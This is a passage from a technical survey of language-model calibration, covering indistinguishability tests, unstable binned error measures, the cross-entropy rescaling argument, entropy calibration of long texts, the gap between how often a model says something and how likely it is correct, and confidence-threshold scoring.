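Another standard requires that no simple test of any kind can tell the model's text from real text, which removes the need to choose groups. Cao and Vempala (2025) study this standard in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Each of their tests is a small neural network that receives the beginning of a real text followed by k tokens, either from the same text or from the model. The test either flags the passage or does not. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags real ones, averaged over positions in the text. A model meets the standard if no test up to a given size has an advantage above a small tolerance ε (not the bin width above).

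A trigram model easily fails a test that reads four or more tokens, because such a test can detect ungrammatical text. Cao and Vempala prove that training for next-token prediction alone can produce a model that passes, without anyone specifying the tests. Suppose a test flags 5 percent of the model's passages and 1 percent of real ones, an advantage of 0.04. We could then improve the model by making every flagged passage slightly less likely. Cao and Vempala show that if a test has advantage a, a moderately larger network can reduce the average next-token loss (the cross-entropy per token) by at least a²/4k, where k is the number of tokens the test reads. So if no such network can reduce the loss by that much, no test of the given size has that advantage. The required model size grows with k and the size of the tests, but not with document length.

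The theorem covers only recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a given size. The resulting model may also take exponentially long to run, which seems unavoidable for some texts. For example, a small test can check whether a list of prime factors is correct, but finding the factors of a large number is believed to be intractable.

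In most respects this is a much stronger standard than calibration. A test can respond to topic, grammar or logic, so it could detect a model that writes about medicine twice as often as people do. It can even detect a model with g = p that always uses the same wording for each statement. But the standard doesn't guarantee that g is close to p on rare statements. A difference on a statement that occurs one time in a million is far below any realistic tolerance. Many such differences could add up, but a small test can't contain a list of who ate what for lunch, so it can't identify the false reports.

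### Unstable scores

Wider bins do not fully solve the problem of ties, because nearly equal predictions can still fall on opposite sides of a bin edge. With ε = 0.7 instead of 0.5, one boundary lies at 0.3, between the 0.301 and 0.299 of the tie-broken model. The model's generative calibration error rises from 0 to 0.099. The usual binned ECE has the same defect. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) notes that an arbitrarily small change can split identical predictions between two bins and produce a large error.

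Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, show how much the choice of groups can matter for language models that state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Each of the six models they studied used just three values for 78 to 92 percent of its responses, typically round numbers such as 90, 95 or 100. For the same answers and stated confidences on one set of multiple-choice questions, LLaMA-4-Maverick had an ECE of 0.115 with ten bins of equal width, 0.145 with twenty bins of equal width, and 0.078 with ten bins that each held the same number of answers.

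No number of bins is right for every purpose. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) distinguishes two sources of error. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel out, and the averages in each bin are subject to chance. Using fewer bins hides more of the opposite errors, while using more bins leaves fewer cases in each, so chance has a larger effect. A better estimation method cannot fully solve this problem because, according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the squared version of ECE without some assumptions about the data.

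Changing the number of bins often affects comparisons less than it affects the scores themselves. Dai and Wang found that a scale of 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE than 0 to 100 whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that the models LLaMA-3 and Aya were much worse calibrated in other languages than in English for every choice from 5 to 25 bins. This is also a calibration failure in groups defined by content, and an average over all languages would partly hide it.

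### Scores that reward vagueness

Changing the number of bins can even reverse which of two models looks better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of an image classifier saved at different stages of training. Under a standard binned measure, the more accurate versions could look better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones, depending on whether there were 5 bins or 2,000.

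They trace this to the measure's incentive to give the same forecast for every event. Suppose the true chances of n events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An honest forecaster who knows these chances and reports them will have forecasts in m bins, with about n/m events in each. Chance alone then produces an error of around √(m/n). A forecaster who says 50 percent every time has all the events in one bin and an error of around √(1/n). With 10,000 events and 100 bins, the errors are roughly 0.1 for the honest forecaster and 0.01 for the one whose forecasts are useless.

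Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that this also happens with measures other than ECE. For all the calibration measures they considered, including the smooth calibration error, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. For generated statements, the uniform distribution is the counterpart of the average forecast. It scores 0 in every column of the table above, so anyone who tuned a model only for low miscalibration could succeed by making g flatter.

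A forecaster who makes predictions one day at a time has another way to cheat. In an example that Gokul and colleagues repeat from earlier work, the weather is a fair coin toss for the first third of the days, then always dry, then always wet. The honest forecasts are 50, 0 and 100 percent. But if slightly more than half of the coin-toss days turn out wet, the forecaster can also announce 50 percent on a few dry days, until exactly half of the days with that forecast are wet. The ECE is then 0, which is lower than honest forecasts would usually achieve. Gokul and colleagues prove that for such day-by-day forecasts, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can completely remove the incentive to cheat, though a measure can make the possible gain extremely small.

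There is a complete solution when all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. Hartline and colleagues choose a random boundary between 0 and 1 and divide the forecasts into those below it and those above. In each bin, they add up the differences between forecast and outcome and square the total. The score is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all possible boundaries and divided by the square of the number of forecasts. Part of its expected value depends on the forecasts and is zero if they are honest. The rest comes from chance and is the same for everyone, so a forecaster cannot expect to gain by being vague. Lu and colleagues use the same squaring with many bins, and their rankings of image classifiers stayed stable when the number of bins changed. They warn that this stability may not carry over to post-trained language models, whose confidence can be too far from calibrated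 for their guarantee to apply.

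## A test at one threshold, and why training tends to pass it

Kalai and colleagues use a simpler measure than these, with only two groups. They pick one threshold and ask whether the responses to which the model assigns a higher probability make up the same share of real text as of the model's output. The test is weak, but they give a short argument that a model trained in the usual way should nearly pass it. The same argument works for finer groups. It is harder to apply to long texts, because the long texts that base models write differ measurably from real ones.

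### Two groups and an audit

Kalai and colleagues work with whole responses, such as a document or an answer, instead of statements. This makes g easier to compute, since it needs no sum over wordings. They assume a finite set of plausible responses, each either valid or an error. Let E be the set of errors and |E| their number. A is the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and

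δ = |g(A) − p(A)|.

A contains the responses that the model generates with probability above 1/|E|, which is the probability each error would have if a model chose among the errors at random. Their bound on a model's error rate uses the same threshold. Suppose the response is a date for somebody's birthday. Of the 365 dates, 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364. If a model gives one date a probability of 90 percent, that date is in A. If it gives every date a probability of 1/365, A is empty, because 1/365 is slightly below the threshold.

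The second model is the uniform distribution, which always passes. It gives each plausible response a probability of one divided by the number of plausible responses. This is less than 1/|E| because the plausible responses include valid ones as well as the errors in E. A is therefore empty, so g(A), p(A) and δ are all zero.

In terms of the earlier measures, δ is half the sum of |p(B) − g(B)| over two groups, A and everything else. Every calibrated model has δ = 0, and δ is never larger than the unbinned miscalibration. But a model can have δ = 0 without being calibrated. The four-level model of the six statements, for example, has a miscalibration of 0.1. With the threshold at 0.15, A contains statements 1 and 2, which make up 70 percent of the model's output and 60 percent of real text, so δ is 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.07 adds statements 3 and 4 to A, which then makes up 90 percent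 of both, so δ is 0. Kalai and colleagues compare this test to checking a weather forecaster only on the days when the announced chance of rain was above a certain level.

An auditor can estimate δ without knowing p for any single response. The auditor collects real texts and model outputs, computes g for each, and counts how many in each collection are above the threshold. If 9,000 of 10,000 real texts and 8,000 of 10,000 outputs are above it, the estimate is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, with a standard error of 0.005.

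To estimate δ, the auditor has to know |E|. This is easy for birthdays but not for free text, where nobody can list the plausible errors, though the same samples can still show the gap at many other thresholds. Kalai and colleagues also suggest using training examples as the real texts, but a model may have memorised them. If a model only repeats its training examples, and there are fewer of them than there are errors, then all its outputs and all the training examples are above the threshold, so the estimate of δ is zero. But if a fifth of fresh text is not in the training data, the real δ is 0.2. Using text that the model did not train on avoids this problem.

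### Why a gap leaves room for a lower loss

Kalai and colleagues justify a small δ by asking what happens to the cross-entropy if we make every response in A more or less likely by the same factor. Write L for the cross-entropy, the average of −log g(x) over real text. Multiply the probability of each response in A by s and leave the others alone. The probabilities in A now add up to s·g(A) and the rest still add up to 1 − g(A), so to get a total of 1 we divide everything by

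Z = s·g(A) + 1 − g(A).

This changes the loss in two ways. For real texts in A, which are a share p(A) of all real texts, −log g falls by log s. For every real text, −log g rises by log Z because of the division. The new loss is therefore

L(s) = L − p(A)·log s + log Z.

The derivative of the loss with respect to s is −p(A)/s + g(A)/Z. At s = 1, Z is also 1, so the derivative is g(A) − p(A), and its absolute value is δ. Unless δ is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss, so the model is not at a minimum.

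Take the numbers from the audit, g(A) = 0.8 and p(A) = 0.9. The derivative is −0.1, so raising s from 1 to 1.01 lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The derivative reaches zero at

s = p(A)·(1 − g(A)) / [g(A)·(1 − p(A))] = 0.18 / 0.08 = 2.25.

Z is then 2.25 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 2, and the share of the output in A becomes 1.8/2 = 0.9, the same as in real text. The loss falls by 0.9·ln 2.25 − ln 2, or about 0.037 nats.

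The saving shrinks much faster than the gap. If p(A) were 0.81 instead of 0.9, the gap would be a tenth as large, but the best s would save only about 0.0003 nats, less than a hundredth as much. The saving is also per response, so a longer response spreads it over more tokens. Training therefore pushes strongly against a large gap in short responses and only weakly against a small gap in long ones.

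The same calculation works for any number of groups. If each group B has its own factor s(B), Z becomes the sum of s(B)·g(B) over all groups. The derivative of the loss with respect to s(B), with all factors at 1, is g(B) − p(B). If no such rescaling can lower the loss, p(B) = g(B) for every group. When each group consists of all responses with the same g, this is the full definition of calibration, applied to responses instead of statements.

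The best factor for each group is p(B)/g(B). For the four-level model, this means multiplying the probability of statement 1 by 0.8 and those of statements 3 and 4 by 1.5, and leaving the rest unchanged. The resulting probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05, which are the coarsening of p over the model's groups. The cross-entropy falls from 2.29 to 2.25 bits, but stays above the perfect model's 2.12 bits because rescaling whole groups cannot correct errors inside them.

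Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for models that answer questions. They consider adjustments that depend only on the model's confidence in its most common answer, and that raise or lower the probability of all wordings of that answer together. Confidence matches accuracy if and only if no such adjustment lowers the cross-entropy. For example, if a model is right 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent, making its most common answer less likely in those cases would lower the cross-entropy.

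### From a possible improvement to a trained model

The derivation is exact, but it doesn't prove that training finds the improvement. It is also local, because a derivative of zero rules out a gain only from rescaling these particular groups. Other changes could still lower the loss, so the model may still be far from p. This locality makes the argument plausible for real models, which nobody expects to reach the lowest possible loss.

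A more serious assumption is that the model can make the rescaling at all. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where it can't. Half of the examples have the label 0 and inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have the label 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a 1 is therefore 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit these steps with a smooth S-shaped curve. The curve with the lowest cross-entropy is badly calibrated, while a constant prediction of one half is perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss. Minimising the loss makes calibration worse here because logistic regression can't change the shape of its curve to correct the predictions.

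A neural network is more flexible, since a few extra layers can apply almost any smooth correction to its output. Błasiok and colleagues prove that if no gentle correction of a yes-or-no predictor would reduce its squared error by much, its smooth calibration error is small. The square of the calibration error is at most the largest possible reduction, so if corrections could reduce the squared error by no more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. Błasiok and colleagues find it plausible, but do not prove, that such corrections would barely improve well-trained networks.

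Language models face another difficulty, because they generate a response one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, and not only to next-word predictors. That is true of the derivation, but how a model generates text affects whether it can do the rescaling. To make all of A more likely by a factor s, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

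1 + (s − 1)·c,

where c is the chance that the response will end up in A if it continues with that token, and then divide so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before the first word, in other words, the model already needs an estimate of where its response is heading. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given estimates of this kind, their own adjustments take only a small extra circuit.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether calibration is related to how easily a model's answers can be predicted in advance. For each of five base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a school maths problem alone, how often the model would give each answer. Models whose add-on predicted this well were also well calibrated. Base models lost their calibration on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, which makes the prediction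 hard because the answer depends on reasoning not yet written. The result fits the theory, but it is a correlation over one family of models and one set of problems. Nakkiran and colleagues call their overall mechanism a conjecture because they have fully proved only one of its three steps.

The p in the argument is also the distribution the model trains on. If developers train a model many times over on a small dataset, its training loss can reach a minimum while its loss on new data does not. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated. Large language models often train on most of their data only once, so their two losses are nearly the same. But as in the example of sport and medicine, a model can be calibrated over all its training text and still be miscalibrated on one subject.

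The argument stops applying when training no longer minimises cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with cross-entropy, and both were better calibrated than a third version that developers had further trained on preferences between answers. This comparison is some of the best evidence that cross-entropy is responsible for the calibration, because the three versions share a common origin. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 likewise show better calibration before reinforcement learning than after it.

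### A test on long texts

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gave a more general form of the rescaling argument long before δ was introduced. It multiplies the model's probability for each text by exp(α·f), where f is any numerical property of the text, then divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1. At α = 0, the derivative of the loss with respect to α is the average of f over the model's texts minus its average over real texts. If f is 1 for texts in A and 0 for all others, the absolute value of this difference is δ.

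They were interested in a different choice, f = −log g. The average of f over real text is then the model's log loss (also called cross-entropy), and the average over the model's own text is its entropy. A model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, meaning it is as uncertain on average about its own text as about real text.

A model that is calibrated over whole texts must also be entropy calibrated. All texts in a group have the same −log g, and each group is equally common in both sources, so the model's entropy equals its log loss. If the two differ, the model is not calibrated over whole texts. The difference is p(A) − g(A) added up over all thresholds on a logarithmic scale, so when it isn't zero, δ must be above zero at some of them. Equal averages prove much less, because too much uncertainty in some texts can cancel too little in others.

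Braverman and colleagues found large differences between loss and entropy in the models of the time. They reported both as perplexity, the exponential of the loss or entropy per word, which can be read as the number of equally likely next words. For GPT-2, a 2019 model, perplexity was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 on the model's own long texts, a difference of about 0.95 nats per word. For three other models, it rose from 58.3 to 93.1, from 29.8 to 49.4, and from 28.1 to 34.7.

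Cao and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on 19 base models from four families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, along with any prompt or problem it was written for, and had the model continue the text for up to 1,024 tokens. They used 5,000 examples of each kind of text and found the rise in entropy described earlier.

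To explain why size helps so little, they describe a toy model that writes normally until it produces a token it saw only once in training, after which its text becomes much more random. At each step, the chance of producing such a token is the share of training tokens that occur exactly once, which is the monofact rate applied to tokens instead of facts. If the frequency of a token falls with its rank r as 1/r^a, this share falls roughly as m^(1/a − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. In ordinary prose a is close to 1, so the share hardly falls as the training data grows.

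| | a | Predicted exponent | Observed, older models | Observed, newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.918 | 0.089 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The gap between entropy and log loss shrinks as a power of model size. With an observed exponent of −0.13, a model ten times larger still has 74 percent of the gap, and with −0.35 it has 45 percent. The toy model correctly predicts that code improves faster than prose, but there are only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues ask for more before anyone relies on the relationship.

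Today's chatbots can nevertheless write long and coherent texts. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely, reduces the entropy but raises the log loss, and so does training a model to follow instructions. In the largest instruction-tuned models, the entropy is now too low. These methods make the text more coherent by removing some of the variety found in real text.

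### Corrections that look ahead

The general rescaling argument implies that this drawback is avoidable. If entropy and log loss differ, some reweighting of whole texts makes them equal and lowers the loss. Braverman and colleagues show that this can be done by raising the probability of every text to the same power and dividing by the new total. But the total is a sum over all possible texts, which nobody can compute. Lowering the temperature one token at a time gives a different result because it ignores the text likely to follow each token.

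They therefore tried an approximation that adjusts each candidate word's probability according to how uncertain the model would be about the word after it. For one older model, this cut the perplexity of long generated texts by almost 20 points. Cao and colleagues later proved that a fuller correction is possible in a reasonable time if other models can accurately predict how much entropy remains after each beginning of a text. They consider it impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

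Ahmed and Singh (2026) developed a practical version in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*. Their method, EPIC, estimates the entropy of the next few tokens (usually four) after each candidate and multiplies the candidate's probability by exp(−α × that entropy). They choose α to minimise cross-entropy on separate text. In theory, the lookahead entropy then matches its average on real text and the loss does not rise. To save time, the method uses upper and lower bounds to rule out most candidates, which typically leaves about four entropy estimates per token.

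In experiments, EPIC kept the entropy of generated text close to the target, while common methods that cut off unlikely tokens consistently missed it. With a language model as the judge, EPIC's stories beat those of one such method, min-p, 58 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the next best method. For news summaries, the figures were 56 and 52 percent. EPIC also solved 85.4 percent of a sample of school maths problems, against 79.3 percent for always choosing the most likely token. The reported maths percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 82 problems, which would make EPIC's lead five problems.

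If the best α on the base model's own training distribution is not zero, then training missed an improvement that takes only one extra number and a short look ahead. Ahmed and Singh also allow α to be fitted to a particular task, or even to text from a larger model, and in those cases a nonzero value does not show that training missed such an improvement.

### Do growing errors refute the argument?

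A model calibrated over long texts would have to be entropy calibrated, and the models that Braverman, Cao and their colleagues measured are not. This is evidence against the claim that pretraining produces such calibration. We therefore cannot assume that δ is small for documents just because a model has been pretrained. It may be small at 1/|E|, but it is not small at every threshold.

The rescaling argument still holds, because it only implies that training removes a gap when doing so lowers the loss enough and the correction is easy enough to learn. The reduction in loss can be very small. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a model writes exactly like people, except that at each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to random words for the rest of the text. After 1,000 words, only 37 percent of its texts are still coherent. If A is the set of coherent texts, p(A) is about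 1 and g(A) is 0.37, so δ is 0.63. Removing the fault would lower the loss by about 1 nat per text, or 0.001 nats per word, compared with GPT-2's loss of about 3.2 nats per word. In a ten-word response, the gap of 0.1 from the audit would add almost four times as much loss per word as this fault does.

Cross-entropy is so insensitive to this fault because it scores each prediction after the beginning of a real text, which contains no random words. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates the model's error after a correct beginning from the drift of its own text away from a reference text. A wrong token can't be undone if every token must match the reference. If only the meaning matters, drift starts when the model's text takes on a meaning from which it cannot get back to the right one, and outside checks along the way can reset the drift.

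Short factual answers leave little room for drift, and Nakkiran and colleagues found base models to be well calibrated on them. The evidence is less direct for statements in long texts. A text that turns into gibberish counts toward the empty statement, as most of a trigram model's output does, and this moves g away from p. But a text can also have too much entropy because its wording is unusual, which does not affect how often a model makes each statement.

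## How often something is said versus how likely it is to be correct

Base models have been found to be well calibrated on short answers, meaning that their confidence closely matches how often their answers are right. Kalai and Vempala's definition instead compares how often a model makes a statement with how often people write it. Both properties are called calibration, so evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other. The two coincide only under conditions that ordinary text does not meet.

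### Two properties with one name

Wagner and Abend imagine a model that, when asked whether the Earth is flat or round, answers "round" 80 percent of the time, "flat" 10 percent and "not sure" 10 percent, matching a 2022 survey of American adults. If people write what they told the survey, this model has g = p for its answers, so it is perfectly calibrated by frequency. But 80 percent is far too low as a measure of confidence that the Earth is round. On a thousand settled questions where opinion splits this way, the model's confidence would be 80 percent each time, but its most common answer would always be right.

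A model can also have accurate confidence but the wrong frequencies. Suppose a quiz program answers each question and gives a percentage for its confidence. If 70 percent of the answers it marks "70 percent" are right, and the same holds for every other percentage, its confidence is calibrated. But it writes only quiz answers, so the frequencies of its statements are very different from those in real text.

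The two properties coincide if a question fixes the topic and the text always gives the one correct answer. The true probability p is then 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other. Among all the answers to which a model gives probability 0.7, the average of p is therefore the share that are correct, so matching p on average means being right 70 percent of the time. This no longer holds if writers sometimes get the answer wrong. It also fails when no question fixes the topic, even if writers never make mistakes, because most true statements are rare in text.

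The word "confidence" makes it easy to confuse how often something is said with how likely it is to be correct. Kalai and Vempala introduce calibration by saying that a calibrated predictor's probabilities are "interpretable as accurate confidences", but then define it for generated text by comparing frequencies. Miao and Kearns also describe miscalibration in terms of confidence and calculate it from frequencies. This wording is right for a weather forecast, which is about whether it will rain, but the "confidence" in a generated statement is only about how often people write it.

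Wagner and Abend find a related mistake in research that treats the share of people who choose an answer as the chance that it is correct. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. Typically, about 60 percent will choose the correct answer, but the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If their mistakes have a common cause, such as a popular misconception, the majority may be much less reliable.

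### GPT-4's exam results

The best-known picture of calibration in a language model comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It has two plots, one for the base model and one for the model after reinforcement learning. Both use part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, the model assigns a probability to each of the answers A, B, C and D. OpenAI sorted these answers into bins by probability and plotted the share of correct answers in each bin.

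The base model's bars lie almost exactly on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the error is 0.074, about ten times as large.

Kalai and Vempala reprint both plots and see the change as what their theory suggests, since post-training also reduced hallucination. But they warn in the caption that the plots show calibration on a multiple-choice test, not the "generative calibration" they study. The exam supplies a question and four options, so the model divides its probability among four letters. In their setting there is no question, and the model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible statements. The exam also compares the model's probabilities with an answer key, while generative calibration compares them with p, which is a record of what people write. A model could therefore be perfectly calibrated on the exam and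 still write about lunch ten times as often as people do.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the one-threshold test to models that respond to prompts. An exam question with four options has three possible errors, so the threshold is 1/3. Suppose a model always gives 0.7 to one option and 0.1 to each of the others. Only the top options are above the threshold, and they make up 70 percent of the model's output. If the real text always gives the correct answer, their share of that text equals the share of questions on which the top option is correct. The gap δ is therefore zero exactly when the top option is correct on 70 percent of questions. A test of frequency can thus also be a test of correctness for exam questions, but this does not cover what the model writes without a prompt.

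*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam. On questions where the probability GPT-4 gave its chosen option averaged 0.96, that option was correct 93 percent of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5's chosen option was correct only 55 percent of the time.

These results are for older models, and developers have not published equivalent results for newer ones. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the reports that accompanied major model releases after GPT-4, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3. Some gave results for factual accuracy, but none measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The later evidence therefore comes mainly from outside researchers, who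 can usually study base models only if the developers have released them.

### Calibration over the meanings of answers

The largest of these studies, by Nakkiran and colleagues, included more than 650 evaluations. It used two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, all without answer options. Each prompt began with five worked examples that showed the model whether to answer with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The model then answered the question 50 times, and its confidence in an answer was the share of responses with that meaning. If 35 of them meant "Paris", its confidence in Paris was 70 percent.

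Base models were well calibrated on short answers regardless of their size or accuracy, including models with under a billion parameters. A model that answers few questions correctly can still be calibrated if its answers to hard questions vary enough. Miscalibrated post-trained models were typically overconfident.

When base models reasoned step by step, they became underconfident on school maths problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it was often well short of unanimous. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the correct answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the confidence is only 60 percent, even if the most common answer is right on nearly every such problem. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on a harder set of mainly competition problems.

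Some of the apparent progress between models may come from accuracy alone. A model that is always completely certain has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.5 if it is right half the time and 0.1 if it is right 90 percent of the time. The second model looks much better calibrated, but its confidence is no more informative. Beyond this effect, Nakkiran and colleagues found little relationship between accuracy and calibration among the overconfident models. The effect may partly explain the medical comparison, because both GPT models were almost certain of the answers in question and GPT-4 was right more often.

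The kind of post-training also matters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares four training methods using plots of confidence against accuracy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, gave the worst calibration. A fine-tuning method designed to restore calibration had the lowest error. The version trained with DPO was also the worst calibrated in the comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B. Preference training therefore often damages calibration, but later training can repair at least some of the damage.

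All these experiments concern correctness, but Nakkiran and colleagues calculate confidence from how often a model gives each answer, so they can find good calibration only if that frequency reliably indicates correctness. Wagner and Abend argue that it should not reliably indicate correctness for a model whose task is to answer questions.

### The case against using frequency as confidence

Suppose a model's information makes one answer 70 percent likely to be correct and another 30 percent. If the model always gives the first answer, it is right 70 percent of the time. If it samples the answers in proportion to their chances, it is right with probability

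0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Matching the frequencies lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points, and the loss can be larger when there are more possible answers. If one answer has a 30 percent chance of being correct and ten others have 7 percent each, always giving the first is right 30 percent of the time, while sampling in proportion to those chances is right only about 14 percent of the time. The user gains little from sampling, because someone who asks once sees one answer and cannot tell whether the model would give a different one next time.

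The two stages of training favor different probabilities here. Let a be the probability that the model gives the first of two answers. If the first answer appears 70 percent of the time in the training text, the model's cross-entropy is lowest at a = 0.7. If that answer is also correct 70 percent of the time, the second is correct the other 30 percent, and reinforcement learning gives one point for each correct answer, the average reward is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), or 0.3 + 0.4a, which is highest at a = 1. Wagner and Abend point out that such rewards apply to single outputs, not distributions, so the best policy assigns all probability to the answer with the highest reward. Developers usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

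The problem exists before post-training because much of the text that people write consists of predictions. Suppose a hundred people know that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and each writes down their best guess for the next toss. All of them write "heads". A base model that reproduces this text perfectly also predicts heads every time, though the coin lands tails in 30 percent of tosses. The frequency of a prediction in text would equal the chance of the event only if writers had accurate beliefs and chose their predictions at random in proportion to those beliefs. Wagner and Abend see no reason to expect either in general.

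On this view, when a post-trained model gives an answer more often than that answer is likely to be correct, it is doing what an accurate answerer should do. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat this as a failure of calibration. They also criticize Kalai and Vempala's theorem for assuming that calibration is an appropriate standard for generated text. They propose that a model should state its probabilities in words or numbers, such as "70 percent heads". An agent that aims only for accuracy can do this honestly, because the accurate answer to a question about a probability is that probability.

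The argument is a convincing criticism of using calibration as a goal for chatbots. It does not affect the theorem, which is about what follows if a model is calibrated, not whether it should be. Kalai and Vempala note that prediction and generation have different aims. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that uses the same probabilities to write reports of people's lunches will mostly write false ones.

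The argument is also weaker against using repeated samples to measure confidence than against using a sample as the answer. Someone can ask a base model a question 50 times, give the user only the most common answer, and report its share as the confidence. In the example, this gives the right answer 70 percent of the time with a confidence of about 70 percent, so it doesn't lose the 12 points. But it only works while the model's answers vary. If post-training has moved all the probability to the first answer, every sample is the same and the output no longer contains the information about the other 30 percent.

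The category error can't explain all overconfidence, since models also overstate their confidence when asked for it directly. Hu and colleagues cite the original study of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy for every model tested. Wagner and Abend acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite evidence that they are better calibrated than output probabilities. They think better models and training can fix the remaining problems with stated probabilities, whereas output probabilities would still reflect how often something is said rather than how likely it is to be correct.

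### Answering only above a stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues avoid the conflict by setting different goals for the two stages of training. A base model should match the distribution of text, while a post-trained model should answer when it is confident enough and otherwise say "I don't know". They propose that test questions state the required confidence as a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

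This penalty makes it worth answering exactly when the chance of being right is above t. If that chance is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is zero at c = t and positive above it. The table gives expected scores for the model with one answer at 70 percent and another at 30 percent.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Always the first answer | Sampling in proportion | "I don't know" |
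|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | −0.68 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −3.20 | 0 |

(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) It is best to give the first answer at the two lower thresholds and say "I don't know" at the two higher ones. Sampling in proportion is never best under this scoring rule, which is consistent with Wagner and Abend.

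Most tests don't penalize errors, so even an answer with a 1 percent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit for admitting uncertainty. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have addressed this problem by deducting points for errors.

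Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers only when its confidence is above the stated threshold, whatever that threshold is. This is a form of correctness calibration that doesn't require the model to give percentages. A tester can ask the same questions at several thresholds and compare the rates of right and wrong answers, without adding up the probabilities of every possible wording. Kalai and colleagues leave open whether current models would pass.

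Such a model may be far from calibrated by frequency. It may output "I don't know" much more often than people write it, and its answers depend on the threshold in the question rather than on how people usually write. Stating the threshold also makes the scoring fairer. If the penalty were hidden, a model that often abstains would do best under some penalties, and one that rarely abstains would do best under others. When the threshold is stated, a single model can adjust to it and do best at every threshold.

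### Training models to sample on request

Some requests do call for frequencies. If someone asks for a random number from 1 to 10, every number in the range is acceptable, and what matters is how often each one comes up. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can improve how well models match the requested frequencies. They used 12 already post-trained models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each training prompt named a mathematical distribution and its parameters and asked for one random number from it.

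They compared two kinds of training. In the soft-target version, the model is trained on the exact probability of each next token. Suppose the number is 12 with probability 0.5, 17 with probability 0.2 and 23 with probability 0.3, and each digit is a token. The target for the first digit is then 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the target for the next digit is 2 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and 7 with probability about 0.29. In the hard-target version, the model isn't given these probabilities and trains with ordinary cross-entropy on numbers drawn from the distribution, much as a base model trains on text drawn from p.

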